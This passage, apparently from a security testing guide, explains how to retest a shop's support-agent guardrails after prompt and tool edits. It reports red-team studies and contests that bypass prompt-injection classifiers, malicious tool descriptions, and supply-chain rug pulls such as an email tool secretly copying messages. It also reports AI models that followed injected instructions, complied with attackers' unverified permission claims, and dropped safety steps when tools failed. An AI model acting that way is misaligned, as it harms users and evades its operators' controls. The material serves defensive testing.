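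Some of the people who worked on AutoDojo also built PIGuard and ROPE, two of the ten defenses in the study. ROPE blocks a sensitive tool call if a value in it came from untrusted content. It was among the most robust defenses tested, a result that favors its makers. The PIGuard result is easier to trust because it goes against their interest.

The 28.0% is an average, and the rate varied widely by environment, with 56.3% in banking and 8.6% in travel. It also depended on how much the user left to the agent. The attack got past PIGuard in 17.3% of cases when the request named the action and all its details, and in 54.2% when the request left the choice of action to whatever the agent would read, although the second figure comes from only 24 cases. The shop's agent is in the second, more dangerous position by design, because its job is to read a ticket and work out what to do.

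### Why two studies of one classifier disagree

He and colleagues compared PIGuard with their own defense, AttriGuard, which reruns each proposed tool call with the instruction-like content of the outside data toned down and blocks the call if the agent no longer makes it. They randomly sampled 61 AgentDojo cases and adapted the search attack of Nasr and colleagues. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, fixed attacks got past PIGuard in 3 of the 61 (4.92%) and adaptive attacks in 32 (52.46%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the adaptive rate runs from about 40% to 64%, but even the low end is far above the 4.6% that Ma and colleagues measured on the same model.

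| | Ma and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker knows | General types of defense | The exact defense, the user's task, the agent's inputs and outputs |
| What one text has to do | Work across many user requests | Work in one case |
| Budget | Six rounds per target | 200 tries per case |
| What the rate counts | Cases in which the final text works | Cases in which any try works |
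| Number of cases | 389 | 61 |
| PIGuard, fixed attacks | 0.0% | 4.92% |
| PIGuard, adaptive attacks | 4.6% | 52.46% |

The larger budget cannot explain the whole gap. Among the 32 cases with a successful bypass, the median number of tries was 4.5, so 16 cases, or 26% of all 61, took four tries or fewer.

Knowing the defense may not be the main reason either. When Ma and colleagues gave their attacker the reasons for each failure and PIGuard's internal scores, its success rate on GPT-4o-mini dropped from 28.0% to 23.4%. The optimizing model began writing texts that got through the filter but no longer persuaded the agent to act. In the travel environment, however, separate feedback on each user request raised the rate from 8.6% to 15.7%. Neither study isolates the cause, but the most likely explanation for most of the difference is that the text is tailored to one case, and the case counts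 as lost if any try works.

Every ticket at the shop leads to roughly the same task, so an attacker can guess what the agent will be doing when it reads the text. The attacker can also submit another ticket if one fails, but would not see the guardrail's decisions. A sensible test would tailor each attack to the ticket task, allow a stated number of tries, and withhold the guardrail's internal scores.

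He and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, since a weak result for PIGuard makes AttriGuard look better. They allowed the same 200 tries against every defense, which is fair, but ran AttriGuard at a stronger setting for this test than in their main experiments. Adaptive attacks beat AttriGuard in 4 of the 61 cases (6.56%). All four successful attacks had the same goal, getting the agent to visit a website, which the agent could take for a reasonable step in the user's task. The success rate may therefore be low partly because few of the attack goals blended into the user's task.

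A search that finds no bypass shows only that this attacker failed within this budget, so it helps to test larger budgets too. When He et al. raised the limit from 200 to 500 tries, the attack success rate rose from 52.46% to 57.38% against PIGuard and did not change against AttriGuard. AutoDojo's attack on PIGuard had a success rate of 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. A rate that stops rising as the budget grows is better evidence of a guardrail's strength than a single low rate. However, it may mean only that the attacking program has no new kinds of attack to try, and a different program or a person might still find a bypass.

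### Human red teams

Nasr and colleagues report that people are still better than software at finding new kinds of attack. In their online contest, more than 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching. The participants beat every scenario, whereas the fixed attack beat none.

Public competitions do this on a larger scale. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports on a month-long contest with agents on 22 models. Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 of them (about 3.3%) led to policy violations. Over several turns of conversation, one participant got an assistant to look up and reveal another patient's medical records. The organizers compiled a benchmark from the contest, and its attack success rate was near 100% across all the agents and policies they tested.

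In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena run by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 people competed for a $40,000 prize pool and made about 272,000 attempts in three weeks. Attacks succeeded at least once against all 13 models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A pooled rate of 3% and a benchmark rate near 100% can both be correct because they average over different attacks. The pooled rate counts every attempt, including failed ideas, beginners' first tries and early drafts of attacks that later worked. The benchmark includes only attacks that have succeeded before. Suppose testers try 1,000 attack texts once each, and ten of them work half the time while the other 990 never work. The testers can expect five successes, a pooled rate of 0.5%. If they replay those five texts, about half will succeed again, so the curated set scores about 50% against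 the same agent. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the Claude and GPT models that the attacks had originally beaten, at least half succeeded again.

Selecting attacks that have already worked doesn't guarantee a success rate near 100%, though. The Arena's organizers compiled 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against every model in the competition. Success rates ranged from 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% against Qwen3 VL 235B. Only 44 of the attacks had originally worked on Opus 4.5, and most had originally worked on less robust models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, while the 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. A benchmark's success rate can get close to 100% if its compilers keep only attacks that work on many models, or if a policy fails when any one of several stored attacks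 succeeds.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* likewise notes that attacks developed on robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. An agent that blocks a thousand attacks developed on a weak model may therefore still fail against the first one developed on a robust model. For a team building its own suite, attacks that beat robust models are the better ones to collect.

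Throughout the Arena, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts. Participants were still finding successful attacks when the contest closed, so an unknown number remained. The counts overstate how many different weaknesses they found, because the organizers removed only exact duplicates and a text with one word changed counted as a new success. For several models, the success rate rose somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective approach and reused it. One template, with minimal changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

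The share of scenarios with at least one success is less sensitive to this kind of repetition. It was 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was 35% (13 of 37 scenarios), which is much more concerning than 0.5%.

Dziemian and colleagues call their setting more permissive than typical real conditions. Participants saw the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear, including which tools the agent had used. They also knew the exact tool call they had to cause, including its arguments. A real attacker would first have to discover details such as the identifier of a particular email. The organizers therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn.

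That description fits the information participants had, but not their skill or persistence. Participants varied widely in ability, and a few skilled ones produced a disproportionate share of the successes. The format also didn't let them reply after the agent's first response, whereas a customer in the shop's support chat can. A skilled attacker with less information could still do better than the average participant.

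Human testing is also hard to repeat. If the shop edits its system prompt and invites the same testers back, they will use what they learned the first time, while with new testers a change in the bypass rate may reflect their ability. The Arena's organizers reduced one source of bias by hiding the models' names and shuffling their order for each participant, but this doesn't make it easier to compare two versions tested months apart. Human testers are more useful for finding new attacks, and the team can add the successful ones to the fixed suite.

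### What real attackers tried

Criminals may not need the ingenuity that competitions reward. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a 2026 study by Cisco's threat-intelligence group Talos, is based on prompt logs that attackers left on machines running AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Most of the time the attacker claimed to have permission or to own the equipment, and the model complied without verifying the claim. Other attackers described the work as a security exercise or split it across several sessions. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks.

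In one log, the model objected that a bulk mailing was deceptive, but withdrew its objection after the operator made a single unverified claim about where the addresses had come from. In another, the model began to refuse only after it had written the basic attack software.

Testers cannot calculate a success rate from the logs. Talos obtained them because the attackers had been careless, so careful attackers are probably underrepresented, and nobody knows how many others gave up after a refusal. The attackers also typed their own requests into these tools, so their methods are more relevant to a dishonest customer in the shop's chat than to instructions hidden in a ticket.

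Even so, the logs are a reason to try the simplest attacks first. An automated search that keeps refining texts against a guardrail can miss a plain false statement. At the shop, the false claim of a manager's approval takes almost no effort to test and belongs in the fixed suite for every release.

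## How prompt changes alter a guardrail's decisions

Version 2 of the shop's agent has the same guardrail settings as version 1, but cutting the system prompt from a page to a paragraph could still weaken its guardrails. The editor may have removed a safety rule or added a line that contradicts one. Even if the new prompt keeps every rule, it may make the model less likely to refuse. It may also change how the agent phrases its replies, which the output classifier evaluates. Comparing the two prompts can reveal a missing rule, but only testing can reveal a change in how often the model refuses or in the classifier's decisions.

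### Lost and conflicting rules

Some lines in a system prompt protect the shop although nobody wrote them for that purpose. Suppose the old prompt told the agent to ask for the order number and delivery postcode before discussing an order. The line was meant to help the agent find the right record quickly, but it also made it harder for a stranger to pose as the customer. An editor who kept what looked like safety rules and trimmed the customer-service advice would cut it.

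A shorter prompt can also help, because models follow a few rules better than many. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) added if-then rules to the system prompt of a choose-your-own-adventure game. Recent models handled a few rules reasonably well, but their performance fell towards zero as the number grew. The test had no conflicting rules, attacks, tool calls or long contexts. Some decline is expected from arithmetic alone when a test requires a model to obey every rule. A model that obeys each of 20 rules 95% of the time, independently, obeys all 20 only 36% of the time. The real prompts that Mu and colleagues used, from two public collections of custom chatbots, contained 5.1 rules on average. Adding a rule about the tone of emails could therefore weaken the shop's privacy rule, so the team should retest the old rules whenever it adds a new one.

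How long an agent obeys a rule during a conversation may depend on how the rule is worded. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) compared prohibitions ("never do X") with requirements ("always do Y") in 4,416 trials on 12 models. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the prohibitions 73% of the time at turn 5 of a conversation and 33% at turn 16, while it met the requirements every time. Other models' compliance may decline more slowly. Repeating the prohibitions early enough restored compliance.

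The shop's privacy rule is effectively a prohibition. If the old prompt made the application repeat the rule and the new one states it only once, a test that uses only one-message tickets could give both versions the same score, so some attacks should come late in a long chat. Monitoring may also miss an agent that has stopped following the privacy rule, because it can look obedient if it still signs every reply as instructed.

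*Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) addresses the same problem in robot arms. It cites earlier findings that models recall text less reliably and drift from their system prompt as the context grows, and it reports that a stronger model doesn't remove this risk. Its system stores an obstacle's position outside the conversation and checks each route before the arm moves. The shop's equivalent would be to move the thirty-day refund limit from the prompt into the code that issues refunds.

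Contradictory instructions can enter a prompt without anyone editing it. On July 7, 2025, an update to code upstream of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, reactivated a set of deprecated instructions, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI took the bot offline. The Decoder reports that the old instructions told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements, and that Grok mirrored the tone of posts on X even when they were extremist.

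xAI blamed the system prompt rather than the underlying model. That is the company's own diagnosis, and a convenient one, since a prompt is much quicker to fix than a model. If it is right, a reviewer who compared only the saved prompt files could have missed the change, because code inserted the instructions. Testers should record the complete text that the model receives.

A prompt line can also do damage only when combined with other lines. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to make its coding agent, Claude Code, less wordy. According to The Decoder, the instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic says that it hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. InfoQ (2026) reports that weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions, but broader tests during the later investigation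 found a 3% drop in quality on both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

This incident concerned code quality, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that a guardrail failed. But a bypass suite can miss a regression for the same reason if the team tests only the behavior the edit was meant to change. For example, a limit on reply length may lead the support agent to stop asking who the customer is, and the team may not test for this because the limit seems unrelated to privacy.

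### Willingness to refuse

If every rule survives the edit and the agent refuses fewer attacks than before, there are two possible explanations. The model may have become worse at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, or it may have become less willing to refuse anything. Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates them with two measured rates:

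- the hit rate H, the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses
- the false-alarm rate FA, the share of safe requests that it refuses, which is a form of over-blocking

The theory treats each request as having some degree of apparent danger, and the model as refusing whatever lies above a threshold. Safe and unsafe requests form two overlapping bell curves along this scale. The distance between the centers of the curves is the discriminability, d'. The position of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the centers, is the criterion, c. Both follow from the two rates:

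d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0, z(90%) = 1.28 and z(10%) = −1.28. A higher d' means better separation. A higher c means that the model is more reluctant to refuse. Solving the two equations for the rates gives

z(H) = d'/2 − c and z(FA) = −d'/2 − c

so a rise in c lowers both rates, while a fall in d' lowers H and raises FA.

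Suppose version 1 refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones, so d' = 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 and c = 0. An edit that tells the agent to be as helpful as possible then raises c by 0.5 and leaves d' unchanged. The model now refuses about 78% of unsafe requests (z(H) = 1.28 − 0.5 = 0.78) and about 4% of safe ones (z(FA) = −1.28 − 0.5 = −1.78). The last row of the table shows a different edit, which makes the model worse at distinguishing unsafe requests from safe ones.

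| | d' | c | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 2.56 | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| Less willing to refuse | 2.56 | 0.5 | 78% | 4% |
| Worse at telling requests apart | 2.00 | 0 | 84% | 16% |

Most dashboards would show the edited agent, which is less willing to refuse, as an improvement. If 100 of every 10,000 requests are unsafe, version 1 makes about 1,000 mistakes: it wrongly refuses 990 safe requests and lets 10 unsafe ones through. The edited version makes about 390, wrongly refusing 370 safe requests and letting 22 unsafe ones through. Overall accuracy and a test of helpfulness alone would both favor the edit, even though it more than doubles the number of unsafe requests let through.

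The shop might still accept 12 more unsafe replies to avoid wrongly refusing 620 customers if the harm is a discount code given out too freely, but probably not if it is a stranger's home address. The team can make that choice only if it measures both error rates. Some of the safe requests in the test should resemble unsafe ones, such as a customer asking for the address on their own order.

A perfect score needs adjusting because z(100%) is infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the number of hits and one to the total. If the agent refuses all 50 unsafe requests, the corrected hit rate is 50.5/51, or 99%.

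When a guardrail's threshold moves, the verdict changes only for requests close to it. There is some evidence that refusals cluster this way. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, took about 65 requests that two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, had refused, and reworded each one 25 times. The models still refused about 95% of the reworded requests. If all the requests had been equally likely to succeed when reworded, roughly 70% would have succeeded at least once in 25 tries. Only 28% did on GPT-4o and 32% on GPT-4.1, so a minority of requests produced most of the successes.

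Heverin changed the user's wording, not the system prompt, but the result suggests that a fixed suite should include requests that version 1 refuses in most runs and accepts in a few. Decisions on these requests are the most likely to change after a prompt edit. A suite that contains only blatant attacks may show no difference.

### What prompt wording changed on 13 models

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured d' and c under 72 system prompts. The prompts fell into eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. Each family had three levels of clarity, with three wordings at each level. Vague prompts only named the priority, explicit ones stated when to apply it, and the clearest also gave instructions for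 doubtful cases. The requests stayed the same throughout, so any difference in a model's responses had to come from the prompt or from chance.

The prompt family affected the criterion much more than discriminability. Partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains after the other factors have accounted for theirs, was .286 for the criterion and .080 for discriminability. The criterion averaged .302 under prompts that put refusing first and .553 under prompts that put answering first, and it was lower under the refusing-first prompts on all 13 models. At a d' of 2.37, close to the study's average, those criteria would mean refusing 81% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones under refusing-first prompts, compared with 74% and 4% under answering-first prompts.

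Discriminability (d') changed slightly, averaging 2.46 under the answer-first prompts and 2.25 under the evidence-first prompts. This gap of 0.21 shifts z(H) and z(FA) by only about 0.1 each, while the gap of 0.25 in the criterion shifts each by the full 0.25. The direction of the d' differences also varied from model to model. The choice of model mattered far more than any prompt, with a partial eta squared of .914 for discriminability.

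The criterion fell as prompts became clearer, from .506 under vague prompts to .435 under explicit ones and .363 under those with a rule for doubtful cases, while d' hardly changed. If the shop's old page explained when the privacy rule applied and what to do when unsure, and the new prompt has a single line, these results suggest that version 2 will refuse a little less often. By the same conversion as before, going from the clearest level to the vaguest would lower the hit rate from about 79% to 75%. Restoring the detail may recover those refusals, but the longer text probably won't make the model better at telling which requests to refuse.

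Gupta and Tanwisuth measured refusals in single exchanges, with no tool calls, and they leave open whether the result extends to agents. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, labeled the responses. One human rater checked 105 of them and agreed with the final labels on 72. In most of the disagreements, the rater classed the answer as safe help, meaning a limited answer or a harmless alternative. The analysis counts these answers and clarifying questions as non-refusals, even when they are the right response to an unsafe request. An edit that turned flat refusals into questions would therefore lower H without making the agent more dangerous.

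The figures for the newest models are based on few requests. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 each, while the ten open-weight models received 850 each. Only 8 of the 28 requests shared by all the models were unsafe, so each unsafe request accounted for 12.5 percentage points of the hit rate. The larger effect on the criterion still appeared when the analysis covered only the ten models with full data.

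A prompt can sometimes do more than move the threshold for refusing. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found that a safety prompt made all three models they tested safer, while wrongful refusals rose on two and fell slightly on the third. Moving the threshold alone cannot reduce both harmful answers and wrongful refusals, so where both fall, the prompt has probably directed the model's attention to something it was overlooking. Where harmful answers fall but wrongful refusals rise, testers need both rates to work out how much of the gain comes from better separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

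### From refusing to acting

For an agent, it matters more whether the prompt changes its tool calls. Cartagena and Teixeira tested this by adding a few sentences to the end of an otherwise identical system prompt. In one version, they instructed the model to check that an action was authorized before calling any tool, and in another, to call the relevant tools first and use them proactively. The scores below are the percentage of attack runs in which the model attempted no forbidden call.

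| Model | Safety sentences | No addition | Sentences encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 | 80 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 31 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 57 | 33 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38 | 21 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64 | 30 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60 | 23 | 15 |

The safety sentences raised every model's score, with GPT-5.2 going from 31% to 73%. Someone who later removes those few sentences to tidy the prompt can undo that gain. The sentences encouraging tool use are closer to what a product team might add in good faith, because customers complain when an agent answers without looking up their order. They lowered the score on five of the six models, although the drops for Claude and Kimi were too small to be significant after the study corrected for multiple comparisons.

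DeepSeek's score rose from 21% to 50% when the prompt encouraged it to use tools, mostly because it used them less. Runs with no tool call always pass, and their share rose from 7% to 35%. Among runs with at least one call, the score rose only from 14% to 22%. Nobody has explained why the encouragement had the opposite effect, and a team that predicted the result of this edit from the other five models would have been wrong.

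The encouragement also raised forbidden calls on legitimate requests, from 1.8% of runs to 7.7%, which suggests that the models became more likely to call tools in general. This resembles a shift in the criterion, except that the models are acting rather than answering. The safety sentences left that rate almost unchanged, at 1.9%. That is a good sign, but the shop would still need to check that version 2 completes its ordinary refunds.

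### The text a classifier judges

The output classifier itself is the same in both versions, but even harmless additions to the text it judges can change its verdicts.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how guardrails respond to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application finds documents related to a question and adds them to the prompt. The researchers gave five guardrail models 6,795 harmful queries, first alone and then with five Wikipedia passages attached. Three of the guardrails were versions of Llama Guard, and two were OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models with a classification prompt. The passages did not make any query less harmful, so a robust guardrail would have given the same verdict both times. On average, adding the passages reversed 10.9% of the guardrails' verdicts on queries and 8.4% of their verdicts when they judged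 a model's answer together with the query.

When guardrails reversed their verdicts on harmful queries, 72% of the reversals went from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 did worst. It reversed 24% of its verdicts, about nine in ten of them wrongly, which raised the share of harmful queries it missed by roughly 19 percentage points. Verdicts on answers had no existing labels to check against, so She and colleagues labeled 150 of the reversals by hand and judged 64% of them to be for the worse.

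The pattern was reversed for safe queries, where the guardrails changed about 14% of their verdicts and only a third of the changes were mistakes. Harmless text seems to push the verdict towards "safe" whatever the query is, which corrects some false alarms and hides some real threats. In signal detection terms, the criterion has risen, and here too a test with only safe requests would show an improvement.

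A single retrieved passage caused much of the change in the guardrails' decisions, and further passages added little. The two obvious fixes did little to help. Telling the guardrail to ignore retrieved documents reduced the number of reversals in several cases, but for four of the five guardrails, a larger share of the reversals on harmful queries were mistakes. Having gpt-oss-120b reason longer cut the reversal rate by about half a percentage point on queries and 1.5 points on answers.

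The study added documents to the classifier's input but did not edit a system prompt, so its percentages don't predict what will happen at the shop. A classifier that receives only the agent's final reply doesn't receive the system prompt or the retrieved text, but a prompt edit can still change the reply. If the new prompt tells the agent to open with a friendly greeting and quote the returns policy, a leaked address will reach the classifier surrounded by harmless sentences. The rate of reversals also varied widely with the model that wrote the answers, even when the queries were the same, which is another reason to be cautious about the study's percentages.

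The shop can test its classifier separately from the model's tendency to leak. It collects ordinary replies from version 1 and version 2 to the same tickets, adds the same fictitious customer's address to a copy of each, and runs both the originals and the altered copies through the classifier. The hit rate is the share of altered replies the classifier blocks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of originals it blocks. If the hit rate is lower on version 2's replies, the new prompt has made the classifier less effective, even though the classifier itself is unchanged.

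## How tool changes weaken a guardrail

Version 2 of the shop's agent has a shorter prompt than version 1 and can also send email and issue refunds. The test suite that version 1 passed covers neither of these new abilities. Tools can also change in less obvious ways. Someone may rewrite a tool's description, a supplier may ship new code under an old name, a credential may gain rights, or a tool may stop responding and the agent may work around it. These changes break different assumptions behind the earlier test, so what to retest depends on what changed.

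| Change | What the earlier test assumed | What a new test has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The suite covers every action and every source of outside text | Calls to the new tool, and sequences that combine it with the old ones |
| Edited description or input format | The model reads the same text when it chooses a call | Calls and arguments for every tool, including tools nobody edited |
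| New implementation | The same call has the same effect | What the tool sends, reads and contacts |
| Wider permissions | A forbidden call fails | The records in the affected system, under the live agent's credentials |
| Tool failure | The tools that a guardrail relies on are working | What the agent does next when one of them fails |

### New tools and their combinations

A planted ticket that took over version 1 of the agent could at worst produce a bad reply, but in version 2 the same ticket could make the agent send email to a stranger or issue a refund.

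Replaying the old suite won't reveal this, because its cases test whether private data gets into a reply, and its scoring rule checks only replies. If version 2 emails the address and then writes a reply that leaves it out, the run still passes. The team needs new cases for both tools, with checks on the outbox and the payment records. If the email tool can also read an inbox, anyone who knows the inbox's address can send the agent text, so the team also needs to test attacks that arrive by email.

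The number of tool combinations grows faster than the number of tools. If order matters because the agent reads one tool's output and then calls another, n tools give n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Version 1 has two tools and 2 pairs, while version 2 has four tools and 12 pairs. These pairs are different from the twelve combinations of entry points and tools counted earlier. Adding one tool to n existing ones creates 2n new pairs, so an eleventh tool adds 20.

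Most of these pairs need little testing. The four dangerous pairs in version 2 start with tickets or orders, which both contain text that customers typed, and end with email or refunds. Pairs that start with email or refunds matter less, provided those tools return only a confirmation.

Pairs can also be too short to capture an attack. To steal an address, the agent has to take three steps, which are reading the ticket, looking up a stranger's order and sending the email. There are n(n − 1)(n − 2) ordered triples, so version 1 has none and version 2 has 24. The formulas also leave out sequences in which the agent calls the same tool twice in a row, such as when it sends order details in several small emails. An agent with dozens of tools has too many sequences to test them all, so it makes sense to start with those that begin with an outsider's text and end with an action outside the agent.

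CAISI added tasks to AgentDojo and, for the one involving a malicious script, gave the agent a new action by connecting it to a command line on a Linux system that stood in for the user's computer. CAISI mentions no new access for the other added tasks, so a suite can also lack cases for things the agent's existing tools already allow. The agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, frequently followed the malicious instructions in all the added areas, and the original suite would have missed these failures.

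Two tools that each pass review alone can also be risky together. The security company Cyata found flaws in Anthropic's MCP server for Git, a system for tracking versions of code. The flaws let an attacker run programs when the server was combined with another that gives access to files, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws*. Cyata said that each server might look safe in isolation. Anthropic fixed the flaws in December 2025, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

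New tools are increasingly able to change outside systems. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a survey of 177,436 public tools in which the share that can do this rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

### Edited descriptions and input formats

The model reads tool descriptions before it chooses a tool call, so editing one is much like editing the system prompt, except that the text often comes from a supplier.

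Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, measured how often agents follow malicious instructions in a tool's description. They took 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, added a tool with such a description, and gave the agent an ordinary request. An attack succeeded if the agent used a legitimate tool to carry out the malicious action. Over 1,348 cases and 20 model settings, the average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but it explicitly refused fewer than 3% of the attacks.

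In a successful attack, the agent never called the added tool. The damage appears in calls to other tools, so a tester who reviews only the calls to a newly edited tool would miss it. The most effective attacks, at 46.7%, altered an argument in a call the user had asked for. For the shop, a bad description on the ticket tool might make the agent enter the wrong recipient in the email tool.

Attacks written for tool results are a poor way to test whether an agent resists malicious tool descriptions. Wang and colleagues took malicious instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that hides them in tool results, and put them in tool descriptions instead. On Qwen3-8B, these instructions succeeded in at most 0.1% of cases, while MCPTox's own attacks succeeded in 14.0% with the model's reasoning mode off and 41.8% with it on. The researchers suspect that the InjecAgent instructions become less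 prominent among all the other descriptions. A team that moved its ticket attacks into a description and saw no effect could easily conclude, wrongly, that its agent resists malicious descriptions.

MCPTox scores the call the agent chooses, which a permission check might still have stopped, so its success rates are not bypass rates in the sense used for the shop. It also counts an attack as failed if the agent called the added tool itself, which happened in 18.9% of failures. A release test should treat those runs as a problem, because the code behind a hostile description may also be hostile.

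The models date from 2024 and 2025, and it's hard to extrapolate from them. Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable. Turning on reasoning raised the rate for all four Qwen3 models they tested, but the rate didn't rise steadily with size. With reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter model had a lower rate (27.1%) than the 8-billion one, and the 32-billion model had the highest (58.5%).

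A well-meant edit can also do harm if it removes wording that protects the agent. In *Weighing the Envelope*, Han (2026) gave agents access to a malicious tool and added a label telling the model to inspect a tool's code before calling it, and to treat the tool as high-risk if it could not inspect the code. With the label, the model failed to refuse in 9.4% of runs, down from 90.6%. That rate rose to 61.7% when the agent's memory contained text contradicting the label. A placeholder of equal length had almost no effect, so the protection came from the label's content. If the shop keeps a similar warning in a tool description, someone who shortens descriptions to save space may delete a guardrail.

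The input format needs the same attention. Suppose the refund tool accepts only an order number and always refunds the full price. A developer then adds an optional amount so that the agent can offer partial refunds. A planted instruction can now influence a value that didn't exist in the last test, so the suite needs cases in which the order is right and the amount is wrong. Reviewers should also read the whole tool definition, including any descriptions of individual input fields. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a list of 38 threats to MCP systems, notes that the model reads these descriptions and that they can contain any text.

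### New code behind an old definition

A tool's code isn't in the model's input, so a code change can alter what the agent's choices do without altering the choices themselves. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that in all seven agent frameworks they tested, permission could persist after a tool's code changed, a change that defenses reading only the model's text cannot detect.

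In one documented case, a package called postmark-mcp, an email tool much like the shop's, let agents send messages through the Postmark email service. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the problem, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as promised, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that copied every email to a hidden recipient. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* reports that the copies went to the developer's own server.

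If the shop had used this package, the model's tool call would have had the right customer and text, so a check on that call would not have blocked it. A list of approved network addresses might not have helped either, because a message and its copy go through the same mail service. To catch the change, a tester would have to send an email with the new version and check the full list of recipients at the mail service.

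Users may not have had good reason to trust postmark-mcp in the first place. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to September 15, 2025 and the harmful version to September 17, which left two days to build a reputation. The package also imitated a legitimate Postmark library, so users may have trusted it because of its name.

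On February 17, 2026, an unauthorized party used a stolen publishing credential to release version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool for Cline, an established coding assistant. That version also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the developer's machine. The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) reports that the version was available for about eight hours and that people downloaded it roughly 4,000 times. The maintainers found no other changes, and a researcher at the security company Endor Labs considered the overall impact low. On October 29, 2026, malicious versions of the Claude Code extension were on the marketplace of the code editor Cursor for about 11 hours, according to Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software*. A team that retests its tools weekly could have installed and replaced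 any of these versions between tests.

Security researchers call a harmful change to a tool after its approval a "rug pull". Acharya and Gupta list two related changes. A server can go back to an older version with known flaws, or it can expand a tool's abilities so gradually that no single step looks important. They say no benchmark addresses these changes, although they give one benchmark partial credit for the basic rug pull in their own table. Shen and colleagues include rug pulls in their list of 38 threats, which they limited to threats already demonstrated in a laboratory or in practice.

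Teams can't rely on the public registry of MCP servers to detect tool changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions from 8,900 servers. The registry keeps a history of server descriptions, package names and network addresses, but not of tool definitions, so a tool's behavior can change without leaving any trace in the registry.

### Wider permissions

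Suppose the shop starts offering goodwill payments and gives the refund tool a credential that can pay any customer. Refunds that the permission check used to reject now go through, even if the model attempts them no more often than before.

The team should first look in the old test records for runs in which the agent tried to refund a stranger's order and only the permission check stopped it. Under the new credential, those refunds would probably succeed. The team should replay the runs from an account with the same rights as the live agent and check the payment records to see whether the refunds went through. If the team recorded only the attempts that caused harm, it will have to search for these cases again.

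An agent may also be able to do more than its developer meant to approve, because people tend to approve a tool for its stated purpose, while the permission covers whatever its code can do. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes a flaw in a discontinued tool that lets agents operate a web browser. An attacker could exploit the flaw through a prompt injection to run any command on the machine, although the developer had approved only web browsing. A test that checks only web pages would not find this, so the team has to watch which programs the tool starts.

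### Detours around a failed tool

Agents are useful partly because they keep working when something breaks. If one tool fails, the agent tries again, picks another tool or changes its plan. The new plan can leave out a safety step that the old one included.

This could easily happen at the shop. To apply the thirty-day limit on refunds, the agent needs the delivery date, which it gets from the order lookup. If the lookup times out, the agent might take the date from the customer's ticket instead and pay the refund. In version 1, the same failure would have led to an apology, because the agent couldn't pay refunds.

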